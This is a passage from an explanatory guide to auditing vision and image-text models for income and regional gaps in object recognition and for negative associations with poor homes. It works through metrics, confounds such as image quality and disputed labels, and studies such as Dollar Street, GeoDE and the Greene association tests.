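| Worst-group score | 7.3% | 15% | 5% |

Model A finds twice as many of the poor families' pictures as CLIP does. The ratio between the rates for rich and poor homes improves, but the difference grows by nearly 2 points, so its developer and a critic could truthfully make opposite claims about whether the gap narrowed. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts pictures found or pictures missed. CLIP is 6.9 times as likely to miss a picture from a poor home as one from a rich home (92.7% against 13.5%), and model A is 21 times as likely (85% against 4%).

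Model B has no gap because it performs equally badly for every group. The worst-group score shows this, but the difference and the ratio do not. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for choosing training data, includes a worst-group comparison on Dollar Street by income and on GeoDE by region, and found a smaller gap on GeoDE. When there are many small groups, the worst-group score is often low by chance, a problem that quartiles of equal size largely avoid. It is probably best to publish every group's score, so that readers can calculate whichever figure they prefer, and to judge improvements by the worst group first.

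None of these calculations corrects for doubtful labels. Nwatu and colleagues show grass, a leaf, a newspaper and water among the pictures for "toilet paper". Gustafson and colleagues took Dollar Street pictures whose labels an annotator had already disputed and asked people in several countries for a second opinion. They rejected "toilet paper" more often than any other label, in 88.4% of answers. Some of the 79.2 points must therefore come from pictures that most people wouldn't recognize as toilet paper either.

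### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Zero-shot accuracy reverses the search. Instead of ranking pictures for one topic, the auditor ranks topics for one picture and checks whether the right one is among the first $k$:

$$A_k(g)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}\left[\,t_i\text{ is among the }k\text{ highest-scoring topics for picture }i\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. With $k=1$, the model's first choice must be correct, and with $k=5$, at least one of its top five choices must be correct.

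The fault in the stove example doesn't affect this measure. If a dark room lowers all of a picture's scores by 0.04, the order of the topics for that picture stays the same. But if a model gives one topic high scores for nearly every picture, that topic will displace correct answers, although a search within any single topic would be unaffected. Poor recall with good accuracy therefore probably means that scores shift generally between groups of pictures, while the reverse probably means that the model has trouble with its labels.

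Top-1 accuracy penalises a model for harmless choices between similar labels. Dollar Street has both "couch" and "sofa" among its topics, so a model that answers "couch" for a picture labelled "sofa" is marked wrong. Top-5 accuracy avoids this by accepting the right label anywhere in the model's top five, but it also hides real confusion. It is easier with fewer topics, because five random guesses contain the right answer 5% of the time with 100 topics and 25% with 20. If accuracy on rich homes is already close to 100%, top-5 accuracy can make the gap between rich and poor homes look smaller than it is, because a better model has almost no room to improve on the rich homes.

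Gustafson and colleagues measured the top-5 accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 on Dollar Street. They put each topic name into the 80 sentence templates from the original CLIP study and accepted any of a picture's labels as correct. Accuracy was 25.7 points lower for low-income homes than for high-income homes, and the gaps between regions were similar. The gap exceeded 50 points for the worst-affected topics, which were mostly things found in kitchens and bathrooms. They also tested models with other designs and training methods, including some trained on up to a billion pictures, and most had comparable gaps.

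That 25.7-point fall and the 86.5% of pictures missed come from the same version of CLIP and the same dataset, but they answer different questions and even define poverty differently. Gustafson and colleagues took their income bands from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which assigns each household to the band

$$\text{round}\left(\frac{\log(\text{income})}{3}\right)$$

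With natural logarithms, the boundaries are about $90 and $1,808 a month, so "low income" means less than $90 in one study and up to $195 in the other.

### Averaging over homes

Because each home in Dollar Street supplied so many pictures, *Fairness Indicators* calculates its average hit rates in a different way. One option is to work out accuracy within each home and then average over the $H_g$ homes in the group:

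$$\hat A(g)=\frac{1}{H_g}\sum_{h\in g}\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i\in h}c_i$$

where $n_h$ is the number of pictures from home $h$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the model got picture $i$ right and 0 if not. A family with 200 pictures then counts no more than one with 40.

The margin of error should account for similarities between pictures from the same home. For an accuracy of 50% on a quartile's 9,600 pictures, the textbook margin is about 1 point either way, but it assumes that the pictures are independent. A model that fails on one picture from a dark room will often fail on the next. If results for two pictures from the same home have a correlation of only 0.05, then with 95 pictures per home the variance grows by a factor of $1+94\times0.05=5.7$, and the margin becomes about 2.4 points. To avoid guessing the correlation, the auditor can draw whole homes at random, with replacement, a few thousand times,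 recalculate the gap each time and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

A 25.7-point gap would easily remain after this treatment, but a one-point reduction claimed for a new model might not.

### Predicting where a picture was taken

The geo-localisation probe tests what a model's embeddings contain and makes no use of topic names. The auditor freezes the image encoder, takes a few pictures from each place and fits a linear classifier to their embeddings. For a new picture with embedding $x$, the classifier picks the place

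$$\hat r(x)=\arg\max_r\,(w_r\cdot x+b_r)$$

where the weights $w_r$ and the offset $b_r$ for each place $r$ are all that the auditor trains. If the probe does better than chance, the embeddings contain information about where pictures come from.

Pouget and colleagues proposed this as a measure of cultural diversity, reasoning that a model that has learned how places differ will keep those differences in its embeddings. Tschannen and colleagues used it to compare SigLIP with SigLIP 2, training the probe on ten examples of each place. On GeoDE's six regions, where chance is about 17%, accuracy was 36.2% with SigLIP and 44.4% with a SigLIP 2 model of the same size.

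A model can do well on this test without recognising the object in the picture, because the probe might rely on plug sockets, vegetation or the quality of local phone cameras, none of which helps to name a stove. Nwatu and colleagues warn that image-text models could indirectly identify pictures from low-income homes, and that people could misuse this to discriminate.

If pictures from one Dollar Street home appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can learn to recognise that home's walls and floor. The auditor should therefore keep all of a home's pictures in the same set, which rules out Canada because the dataset has only one Canadian household. Dollar Street's uneven coverage of countries also raises the baseline, since a classifier that always answered "India" would be right for 12% of the pictures.

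### How large the gap is in newer models

Most of the results above are for versions of CLIP that are several years old. Few studies have broken down the recognition scores of newer models by income.

Tschannen and colleagues compared the zero-shot accuracy of SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models of the same size at each income level of Dollar Street. SigLIP 2 had higher overall accuracy (55.2%, up from 52.1%) and was much better at encoding where a picture comes from. But the largest accuracy difference between any two income levels barely changed, from 32.0 points for SigLIP to 31.1 for SigLIP 2.

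SigLIP 2's gap of 31.1 points doesn't mean it is worse than the CLIP version with a gap of 25.7, because the two studies measured the gap differently. Tschannen and colleagues matched Dollar Street's topics to ImageNet's categories, and the matching itself adds errors on photos from poor homes. Gustafson and colleagues used Dollar Street's own topic names, counted an answer as correct if any of the model's five guesses was right, and compared three broad income bands. Only the two SigLIP models' gaps can be compared directly.

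In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, their 2025 paper on labelling objects by function, Nwatu and colleagues repeated their recall test on CLIP and on a larger SigLIP 2. In both models, descriptions of an object's function reduced the recall gap between richer and poorer homes, by a median of 6 points per topic in CLIP and 11 in SigLIP 2. The 11-point reduction suggests that SigLIP 2 has a considerable gap with ordinary topic names. However, the descriptions also lowered CLIP's overall recall.

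*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, September 2026) proposes a score for predicting how well an image classifier will cope with unfamiliar pictures. The score is high if the classifier's outputs differ much more between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. Across 27 ImageNet classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.940 with accuracy on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures, so it is a good guide to which classifiers are more accurate on these pictures.

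Classifiers with higher scores tended to have wider absolute income gaps (a correlation of 0.752), so the better models had gained more on high-income homes. The relative gap showed no significant trend (a correlation of −0.378). For example, if accuracy rises from 30% to 45% in poorer homes and from 40% to 60% in richer ones, the absolute gap grows from 10 points to 15, but the ratio stays at 0.75. Mahbub and Biswas conclude that current designs improve results for all groups without closing the gap between them.

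The correlation of −0.378 just fails the usual 5% test, which requires a magnitude of about 0.38 with 27 models, so the relative gap may be shrinking slowly. The homes in the sample had monthly incomes of $210 to $1,841, a range that excludes all of the poor and rich quartiles in the 2023 study, and the classifiers were not image-text models. The study is decent evidence that general progress in image recognition doesn't remove income gaps by itself, but it can't show how well the newest encoders perform on images from the poorest homes.

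There is even less evidence on chat models. Greene and colleagues' 2024 test of GPT-4V on photographs of rooms examined income, but OpenAI has since replaced that model several times. There seems to be no similar breakdown of object recognition for the chat models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers have used income to study other behaviour. *Beyond Words* (2025) tested whether Dollar Street's family photographs from richer and poorer countries changed models' answers to questions about values on 15 topics. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also studies values, and splits the results of newer models, including Qwen3.6, by income level and race.

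Anyone auditing a current chat model for this gap must therefore run the test themselves. Most such models don't give alignment scores, so the practical choice is to measure top-1 accuracy by showing the model each picture with the same list of topics and asking it to choose one. The list should include "can't tell", and the auditor should report that answer separately for each income group. Otherwise a model that declines to answer about poor homes will look the same as one that gets them wrong.

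## Checking whether the gap has another explanation

A recognition gap shows that a model does worse on pictures from poor homes, but not why. The photographs might be of lower quality, or their labels might be wrong. The model might have trained on too few examples of some kinds of object, or the objects in poor homes might look different from the ones in its training data. These explanations call for different remedies, so an auditor should test them before choosing a remedy.

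Gustafson, Richards and colleagues ran the main tests so far in *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, the published version of the 2023 study that found a 25.7-point gap in CLIP. They hired annotators to examine about 14,000 Dollar Street images of objects that also appear in ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet.

### Poor image quality

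Gustafson and colleagues calculated the correlation, for each of six models, between an image's resolution in dots per inch and whether the right label was among the model's top five guesses. All six correlations were close to zero. The largest was CLIP's, at −0.035, so resolution accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in its accuracy.

Dots per inch is a weak measure of quality because it usually describes how large a file will print, not how much detail it contains. Pixel counts are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues report an average of 11.5 megapixels for African images and 11.1 for European ones. The version of CLIP in the study also shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 0.05 megapixels, which removes most differences in resolution before the encoder processes the image.

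But resolution is only one part of image quality. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that image quality explains very little, yet they also found that CLIP's mistakes on low-income homes were linked to darker lighting, which their resolution test doesn't cover. A dim photograph may be the fault of the camera or an accurate picture of a home with little electric light.

A stronger test is to damage good pictures on purpose and measure the effect. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) did this with photographs of household and medical waste. Heavy compression and lower resolution cut two classifiers' scores by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, from about 98 out of 100. The study also compared different phones' pictures of the same kind of waste. For 11 of 13 kinds, accuracy differed by at most 3.6 points between phones. The exceptions were mango and potato peel, where it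 differed by up to 27.6 points. However, one phone had taken all the pictures of the hardest pieces of peel. That phone appeared to lower accuracy because of what people had photographed with it, and cameras in poor homes could appear to do so for the same reason.

Image quality matters more in some other tasks. In *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which tests chat models on primary-school problems, average accuracy fell from 38% on clean images to about 30% on those with moderate faults, such as faded lines from photocopying. An auditor should therefore test how much image quality affects the model and pictures being audited. For Dollar Street, that could mean darkening the photographs of rich homes until they are as dim as those of poor homes, then measuring the gap again.

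### Wrong or disputed labels

The annotators, who came from Indonesia, could also say whether they agreed with an image's label. They disputed 2,476 labels, or 18.1% of those they checked. Gustafson and colleagues suspected a cultural difference, since people in one region might call something a sofa that people elsewhere would not. That is why they sought second opinions on the disputed images from raters on several continents. (The main text gives 79 raters from six countries, the appendix 44 from five.)

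Raters from an image's own region rejected its label in 49.1% of cases, compared with 46.8% for raters from elsewhere. If the labels reflected local ideas about objects, raters from the region should have accepted them more often than outsiders did. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that regional differences in perception are not a major source of variation in the dataset.

That seems right, but a "region" here is a whole continent, so a Nigerian rater counts as local for a picture from Burundi but may never have lived in a home like the one it shows. The raters also saw only images that Indonesian annotators had already disputed, so the test would miss labels that seem natural in Indonesia but odd in Brazil.

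Another, simpler reason why local raters might do no better is that the labels may not be the families' own words. The photographers worked from Gapminder's list and, according to Gaviria Rojas and colleagues, the tags describe an object's function, so a clay pot could be tagged "refrigerator" whatever the family called it. Gustafson and colleagues, however, believed that household members had supplied the labels.

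The similar rejection rates are therefore evidence against cultural disagreement, but not against bad labels. Both groups rejected nearly half of the disputed labels, or about 9% of all the labels checked. Errors on that scale could create part of an income gap if they were concentrated in poor homes. They may well be, since four of the ten most disputed topics (toilet paper, sofas, showers and kitchen sinks) are also among the ten with the widest income gaps. An auditor could check this by measuring the gap again without the disputed images. Gustafson and colleagues don't report that result, but their public data records whether the annotator agreed with each label.

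Changing the wording is another way to test the labels. In 2025, Nwatu and colleagues tried descriptions of function, which narrowed the gap but also lowered CLIP's overall recall. That result is hard to interpret alone, because a gap can shrink when a model gets worse at everything. The team also combined topic names with functions, as in "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils". Recall then rose markedly for the lower-income quartiles and fell slightly for the higher ones. The pictures were the same in both tests, so some of the original gap must have come from the words.

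How much is unclear, because CLIP often matches such descriptions to the wrong objects. When Nwatu and colleagues searched for an object that cleans dishes and utensils, CLIP returned pictures of the utensils.

### Too few examples of a class

A model might do badly on stoves because it has trained on few pictures of stoves. Gustafson and colleagues compared the number of images in each ImageNet-21K class with five models' accuracy on that class. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.22, so class size explains between 1% and 5% of the variation in accuracy. They left out CLIP because OpenAI has not released its training data.

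This rules out less than it seems to, because a class has the same number of training images whether the test picture comes from a rich home or a poor one. Class size can explain why a model does worse on pictures of stoves than on pictures of beds, but it can't easily explain why the same model does worse on stoves in poor homes than on stoves in rich ones.

The mix of pictures within a class could explain that. A thousand training images of stoves do little to help a model recognize a charcoal burner if they all show gas or electric cookers. To test this, an auditor would have to count the charcoal burners in the training images, which requires access to the data and someone to look through it.

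### Objects that look different

DeVries and colleagues had blamed errors on differences in appearance and setting. To measure these differences, Gustafson and colleagues borrowed a method from *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023). For each topic, they chose as "prototypes" the three images that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, had labelled correctly with the highest confidence. Annotators compared every other image of the topic with these three and ticked which of sixteen factors set it apart. The factors included pose, background, colour, pattern, shape, texture, darker lighting and an object blocking the view.

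Annotators ticked 3.2 factors per image on average, most often pose, background and pattern. Most factors were about equally common at every income level, but annotators ticked texture for 10.2% of low-income images, 4.2% of medium-income ones and 2.0% of high-income ones.

The next step was to check whether topics that look more different across incomes also have larger accuracy gaps. For each topic, let $P_k$ be factor $k$'s share of all the ticks on low-income images, and $Q_k$ its share on high-income images. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two is

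$$D=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\frac12\sum_k Q_k\log\frac{Q_k}{M_k}},\qquad M_k=\frac{P_k+Q_k}{2}$$

The distance is zero if the factors have the same shares in both groups, and it grows as the shares diverge. Roofs differed most between low and high incomes, and vegetable plots were among the topics that differed least. Accuracy fell about three times as much across incomes in the quarter of topics with the largest distances as in the quarter with the smallest.

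To find out which factors go with mistakes, Gustafson and colleagues used an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{P(\text{factor}\mid\text{error})-P(\text{factor})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

A ratio of 0 means a factor is as common among a model's mistakes as among images in general. A ratio of 1 means it is twice as common, and 2 means three times as common, although the paper describes 2 as "2x more likely".

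For CLIP's mistakes on low-income images, the highest ratios were 1.7 for texture, 1.2 for occlusion (something blocking the view) and 0.9 for darker lighting. For its mistakes on high-income images, small objects had the highest ratio, at 2.8. Texture, occlusion and shape were also consistently among the main factors in the other models' mistakes.

The texture figure is worth working through. Weighting the three texture rates by the number of images in each income band gives about 4.8% for all images. A ratio of 1.7 means 2.7 times that rate, so about 13% of CLIP's mistakes on low-income images have the texture mark:

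$$\frac{13.0-4.8}{4.8}\approx1.7$$

This calculation takes images from all incomes as the baseline. Gustafson and colleagues don't state this, but this reading makes their ratios for the income bands consistent with their overall ratio for texture, 0.88. The choice of baseline matters a lot because 10.2% of all low-income images are marked for texture, whether CLIP got them right or wrong. Within poor homes, texture is therefore only about 1.3 times as common among mistakes as among images in general. Most of the 1.7 ratio arises because unusual textures are more common in poor homes.

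CLIP's error rate on low-income images was 33.1%. By the same arithmetic, it would be about 32% on those without the texture mark. Texture alone would then account for roughly 1 point of the 25.7-point gap, or about 6 points if the baseline were low-income images only. Texture probably causes some errors, since a model trained to rely less on it did better on the low-income images with the mark, but it can't be the main reason for the gap.

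The choice of prototypes is a more basic weakness. They were images that were already easy for a standard model, so annotators were in effect listing how each image differed from an easy one. Some link between those differences and mistakes was almost inevitable, especially as the models had similar weaknesses. Prototypes picked at random from each income group, or by people who own such objects, would avoid this. Gustafson and colleagues themselves describe their analysis as "inherently not causal".

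Nwatu and colleagues (2023) looked at variety instead. They suggest that poorer families improvise more, for example by using newspaper or grass as toilet paper, and own fewer standardised products. To measure this, they averaged CLIP's embeddings of each topic for each country and income level, then found the ten closest matches to each average. Toilets in poor Nigerian homes were closest to backyards in rich Chinese homes, and beds in poor Malawian homes were closest to walls in rich French homes. The closest matches had unrelated names in 47% of cases for poor homes and 33% for rich homes.

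They read this as greater variety in poor homes. But the measurement relies on CLIP's own embeddings, so it would give the same result if poor families' beds were easy to tell from walls but CLIP was bad at distinguishing them. People would have to sort the pictures by appearance to settle which explanation is right.

CLIP can also get low-income pictures right for the wrong reason, as when a puddle scored well for "get water". These mistakes make the gap look smaller than it is. An auditor can catch them by adding a rival label such as "a puddle" and checking which label scores higher.

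An object's surroundings might matter as much as its design. *GeoNet*, a dataset for studying how models cope with unfamiliar regions, treats these as separate problems, called context shift and design shift. One way to tell them apart is to crop pictures to the object. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) did this with a deliberately difficult set of household photographs, and accuracy rose by around 20 to 30%. If cropping narrowed the income gap on Dollar Street, the rooms would be part of the cause; otherwise, the objects themselves would be the more likely cause.

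### Hard images or a biased model

If a gap remains after an auditor removes the bad labels, one view is that the images the model gets wrong are simply hard. Dim light, clutter and blocked views make objects difficult to recognise anywhere, and they are more common in poor homes. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) tested six classifiers on artificial images, which have no household or income behind them, and most still struggled with texture, size, style and viewpoint. On this view, a model that fails on a leaf labelled "toilet paper" isn't biased against the poor, because nearly anyone would fail.

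The opposing view is that a picture is "hard" only relative to what a model was trained on. A charcoal stove is easy to recognise for someone who cooks on one every day. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) provides good evidence for this by comparing models trained on baseline data with models trained only on the image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model scored highly. In one comparison, this filter cut the average error on tests made mostly of Western pictures from 20.4% to 19.5%, but raised it on Dollar Street from 61.0% to 67.1%. The other four comparisons showed the same pattern. The test pictures were identical, so their difficulty must depend partly on the training data. But even without the filter, the models got most of Dollar Street wrong.

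Further training also indicates that the pictures contain enough information to recognise most of the objects. MLCommons, which publishes Dollar Street, reports that standard classifiers were 18% accurate for lower-income homes, but at least 70% accurate at every income level after training on some of the dataset. However, this training also teaches a model Dollar Street's odd labels, such as "toothbrush" for a hand, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model originally struggled with unfamiliar objects or unfamiliar naming.

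The two views make different predictions, which an auditor could test:

| Test | If the images are simply hard | If the training data makes them hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people who live in similar homes to name the objects | They are slow or wrong where the model is wrong | They are quick and right |
| Dim and partly cover pictures of rich homes to match those of poor homes | Most of the gap disappears | Most of the gap remains |
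| Train models on different data and test them on the same pictures | The gap stays about the same | The gap changes with the data |
| Train on some poor homes and test on others, with corrected labels | Accuracy on poor homes rises little | Accuracy on poor homes rises sharply |

If the gap closed in the dimming test, lighting would be the immediate cause, but the model might do badly in dim light only because its training pictures were bright.

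Testing people is the most direct way to measure difficulty, because it doesn't rely on a model. *How hard can it be?* (2017) measured the difficulty of 11,540 pictures by timing people as they decided whether each one contained a given kind of object. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), 24 people viewed objects that a classifier had got right or wrong, first for 40 or 150 milliseconds and then for as long as they liked. An auditor could time people naming the objects in Dollar Street pictures, then compare the model's accuracy on pictures from rich and poor homes that took people equally long to name. Difficulty probably wouldn't explain any gap that remained.

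The test needs people from both rich and poor homes, because people also learn from what they see around them. Someone from a rich country may have trouble recognising a charcoal stove, just as CLIP does. The label checks are only a rough substitute for this test. Indonesian annotators accepted about 82% of the labels, which suggests that most of the pictures are clear enough for people to recognise. But they saw the label first, and agreeing that something is a stove is easier than identifying it from the picture alone.

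## Testing whether poor or non-Western scenes get negative labels

A model can correctly identify a poor family's kitchen and still place the picture close to the word "filth" in its embedding space. To test for this kind of association bias, an auditor can count the insulting labels the model gives to pictures of poor or non-Western scenes, or measure how close its embeddings of those pictures are to its embeddings of negative words. With chat models, auditors usually have to ask questions instead.

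### How an embedding association test works

Psychologists use the implicit association test to measure how quickly people pair, for example, certain faces with pleasant or unpleasant words. The version for AI models replaces reaction times with cosine similarities. It needs two sets of images, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of words, $A$ and $B$. For one image with embedding $w$, the score is

$$s(w,A,B)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

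It is positive if the image is closer, on average, to the words in $A$. The effect size then compares the two sets of images:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{standard deviation of }s\text{ over }X\cup Y}$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If both sets have the same number of images, $d$ lies between −2 and 2.

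Here is an example with invented numbers for three rich homes and three poor ones:

| Home | Mean similarity to positive words | Mean similarity to negative words | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich 1 | 0.216 | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Rich 2 | 0.212 | 0.210 | 0.002 |
| Rich 3 | 0.209 | 0.205 | 0.004 |
| Poor 1 | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.001 |
| Poor 2 | 0.203 | 0.208 | −0.005 |
| Poor 3 | 0.207 | 0.209 | −0.002 |

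The rich homes average 0.004 and the poor homes −0.002, a gap of 0.006. The standard deviation of all six scores is 0.004, so $d$ = 0.006 / 0.004 = 1.5. To check whether this could be chance, the auditor can shuffle the "rich" and "poor" tags. There are 20 ways to tag three of the six homes as rich, and only the real tagging gives a gap this large in this direction, so random tagging would produce such a gap 5% of the time.

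If a model gives poor homes lower scores with every word, the subtraction cancels that shift. Dividing by the standard deviation lets us roughly compare models, as it does for alignment scores, but makes it harder to see how small a gap is. A difference of 0.006 could reorder closely ranked search results, but it would usually change a zero-shot label only if the top two labels were almost tied.

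### Home photographs without people

Greene and colleagues counted labels and measured associations, using nearly a million photographs of homes. They left out photographs with people so that any bias would concern the place rather than, for example, the residents' skin colour. They tested GPT-4V, CLIP ViT-B/32 and six older scene classifiers that choose among 365 categories.

The first test ran six classifiers on 1,193 Dollar Street pictures of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. ResNet-50 classified 33% of them correctly, compared with 55% of its usual test pictures. Across the six classifiers, accuracy rose with family income.

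The classifiers were also less certain about poorer homes. Greene and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to category $k$. Entropy is 0 bits if the classifier is sure of one category and about 8.5 bits if it considers all 365 equally likely. It fell as income rose, although income and national development together explained only 9% of its variation.

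Nine of the categories would be offensive labels for someone's home: burial chamber, catacomb, cemetery, jail cell, junkyard, landfill, mausoleum, ruin and slum. At least one appeared among the classifiers' top five guesses for 27% of images, and more often for poorer homes. Five random guesses would include one of the nine about 12% of the time, so uncertainty may produce some of these labels, but random guessing alone can't explain the 27%.

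GPT-4V gave only one label per picture, so its rate of offensive labels isn't comparable with the other models' rates. The table shows its results on Dollar Street, along with CLIP's average score for 20 positive words minus its average for 20 negative ones. Countries are grouped by the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

| Development level | GPT-4V correct | GPT-4V vague | GPT-4V offensive | CLIP, positive minus negative |
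|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 37% | 3% | −0.0026 |
| Medium | 56% | 34% | 2% | −0.0014 |
| High | 79% | 15% | 0.6% | 0.0005 |
| Very high | 91% | 5% | 0% | 0.0027 |

Family income significantly predicted CLIP's score, but adding a country's development level did not significantly improve the prediction. In these pictures, CLIP's negative associations seem to follow poverty more than nationality. Greene and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the gap of 0.0053 between the top and bottom rows is not a standardized effect size and is of little use for comparing CLIP with other models.

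They repeated the tests on 118,690 Airbnb photographs from 219 countries and territories, using only the cheaper half of the listings in each region. Hosts take these pictures to attract guests, so even poor homes should look their best. The differences were smaller this time. The classifiers' average entropy was 3.23 bits in the least developed countries and 3.09 in the most developed, and offensive labels were about 5 percentage points more common in the least developed. GPT-4V gave no offensive labels in a sample of 887 pictures, and its accuracy varied only between 79% and 82%, with no significant trend. The poorest homes in Dollar Street probably have no equivalent on Airbnb, which may be why GPT-4V's large gap disappeared. CLIP's score still rose with development, which explained 18% of the variation between countries.

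The final test used 795,856 Airbnb photographs from more than 3,200 US counties, so differences between countries in climate or building style can't explain a gap. The classifiers gave offensive labels to only 1.4% of pictures, slightly more often in poorer counties. GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 80% in lower-income counties to 91% in higher-income ones, but this comparison used only 570 pictures from seven counties, labelled by one of the researchers. CLIP placed pictures from richer and better-educated counties closer to the positive words.

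The evidence on race was mixed. After Greene and colleagues controlled for income and education, counties with more residents of colour had slightly more positive CLIP scores, but the older classifiers were less certain about pictures from those counties.

### Faces and the word "American"

The first association tests on image-text models used faces rather than homes. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) compared portraits of volunteers with eight "we" words, such as "our" and "familiar", and eight "they" words, such as "them" and "other". The volunteers were recruited in the United States and had stated their own race.

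In CLIP, white faces were closer to the "we" words than Asian faces ($d$ = 0.46) or Latino faces ($d$ = 0.45). White and Black faces did not differ ($d$ = −0.01), so an auditor who compared only those two groups would have missed these differences. CLIP also associated the phrase "a photo of someone who is patriotic" more with white faces than with any other group's.

Wolfe and Caliskan then used CLIP to guide an image generator that turned each portrait into "an American person". The generator lightened the skin of people of all races. BLIP, a related model that can answer questions, answered yes to "Is this person an American?" for 97% of the white volunteers, 68% of the Black ones, 61% of the Latino ones and 3% of the Asian ones.

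### Asking chat models to judge

*VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models, LLaVA-1.6, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2, with multiple-choice questions about generated pictures. The pictures showed people with more than 150 identities, such as "doctor" or "Nepali", doing 75 everyday activities. Most questions used a picture of two people side by side. The questions covered what each person was doing, who was struggling with it, who had a trait such as dishonesty, and whom to hire.

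The models fairly consistently favoured high-status people. They identified doctors and pilots more accurately than coal miners or people in images generated from the word "ghetto". They rated doctors and professors well on all traits and beggars badly. When choosing someone for a role, they often picked urban people and rarely picked plumbers.

The models' answers about nationality were less consistent. They tended to portray Indian, Middle Eastern and Native American people as struggling, and Americans and Britons as coping. They portrayed Indian and Vietnamese people as struggling more when the other person was Western, but the results for Western people didn't depend on the comparison in this way. The models often selected Moroccan and Nepali people for roles despite stereotyping them heavily, and seldom selected Germans and Greeks despite rating them as capable. An auditor therefore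 can't predict which groups a model will select from how negatively it describes them.

Raj and colleagues also ran Llama 3.2 with and without the pictures. Adding the pictures made the model more likely to select British and other European people, and less likely to select Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people. This suggests that some of the bias comes from the images, not just from the language model.

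A generated picture of a "ghetto" man reflects the image generator's stereotype, so the test partly measures the generator's bias. The team found mostly similar patterns in real photographs, but those photographs covered five racial and ethnic groups and couldn't be used to test for wealth bias.

They also tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Qwen3-VL, on 100 pairs of people cooking. These models also tended to favor healthy people and those in higher-status roles. But 100 pairs include only 200 people, so if the sample covered most of the identities, each appeared only once or twice, and the results for particular nationalities are close to anecdotal.

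None of this shows whether a model judges a place more harshly than people do. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) compared seven chat models with twelve residents from community groups, using 100 street scenes in Montreal, half of them photographs and half synthetic. Both groups described the scenes on 30 points, from vegetation to overall impression. Claude Sonnet came closest to the residents, with an average agreement of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

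Most of the models agreed with people more on visible features than on impressions, and they did better where people agreed with each other. For overall impression, residents most often chose "accessible" and "comfortable", while several models overused "not applicable". This looks more like avoiding a judgment than making a negative one, and it resembles GPT-4V's vague answers about poor homes.

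The benchmark doesn't compare rich and poor streets, and each scene had at most three human descriptions. On questions that allowed several answers, Mushkani counted an answer as the consensus if at least half the annotators chose it, so when a scene had two annotators, one person's choice was enough. But an auditor could use the same method in rich and poor neighbourhoods, with more residents describing each scene, to test whether a model rates poor streets lower than their residents do.

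### The choice of words

A common objection to association tests is that the researcher picks the words. Greene and colleagues' positive list includes "vacation" and "paradise", which suit a tidy holiday rental better than a family home. Different lists might widen or narrow the gap.

Some researchers have responded by using words that people have rated for pleasantness. When Ghate and colleagues replaced the words and images in earlier tests with human-rated ones, the share of results with an effect of at least 0.2 in the expected direction rose only from 67.9% to 70.2%. So the overall finding didn't depend much on the original lists. But in tests that used only text, the variance of the effect sizes fell by 34%, so a single result from an arbitrary list may contain a lot of noise. The 2024 study *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* uses a broad taxonomy of words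 rather than a few narrow topics.

An auditor can also measure the problem by drawing many random subsets from a long list, recalculating $d$ for each and reporting the range. If the sign of $d$ changes often, the auditor hasn't found a stable association.

Question wording has a similar effect on chat models. When Raj and colleagues reworded their questions, Llama 3.2's results fully matched more than 60% of the time on average. They consider this robust, but a substantial minority of the results changed at least partly.

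### When a negative word is a fair description

Negative labels can be accurate. Some homes are dirty or damaged, and "poverty", which is on Greene and colleagues' negative list, correctly describes a poor home. A model that failed to associate a collapsing roof with "ruin" would be less accurate. Signs of wealth are also visible in pictures. The NIEHS, a US environmental health institute, describes a study in which a model learned to predict the wealth of neighbourhoods from street photographs, using features such as the condition of buildings.

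Fair description of visible conditions could account for much or even all of CLIP's gap of 0.0053, but the word "poverty" alone can't. It is one of 20 negative words, so to produce the whole gap, its similarity would have to be 20 × 0.0053 = 0.106 higher for homes in the least developed countries than for homes in the most developed, which is a very large difference for CLIP. If five of the words describe visible conditions, for example "poverty", "filth", "rotten", "ugly" and "pollute", each would need a difference of only 0.021, which is quite plausible.

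Scoring the visual and non-visual words separately would test this. "Grief", "murder" and "hatred" can't accurately describe an empty bathroom, so a gap on those words would be much harder to defend. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that many of their words are not very visual, but they don't report separate results. Their data and code are public, so someone else could run the test.

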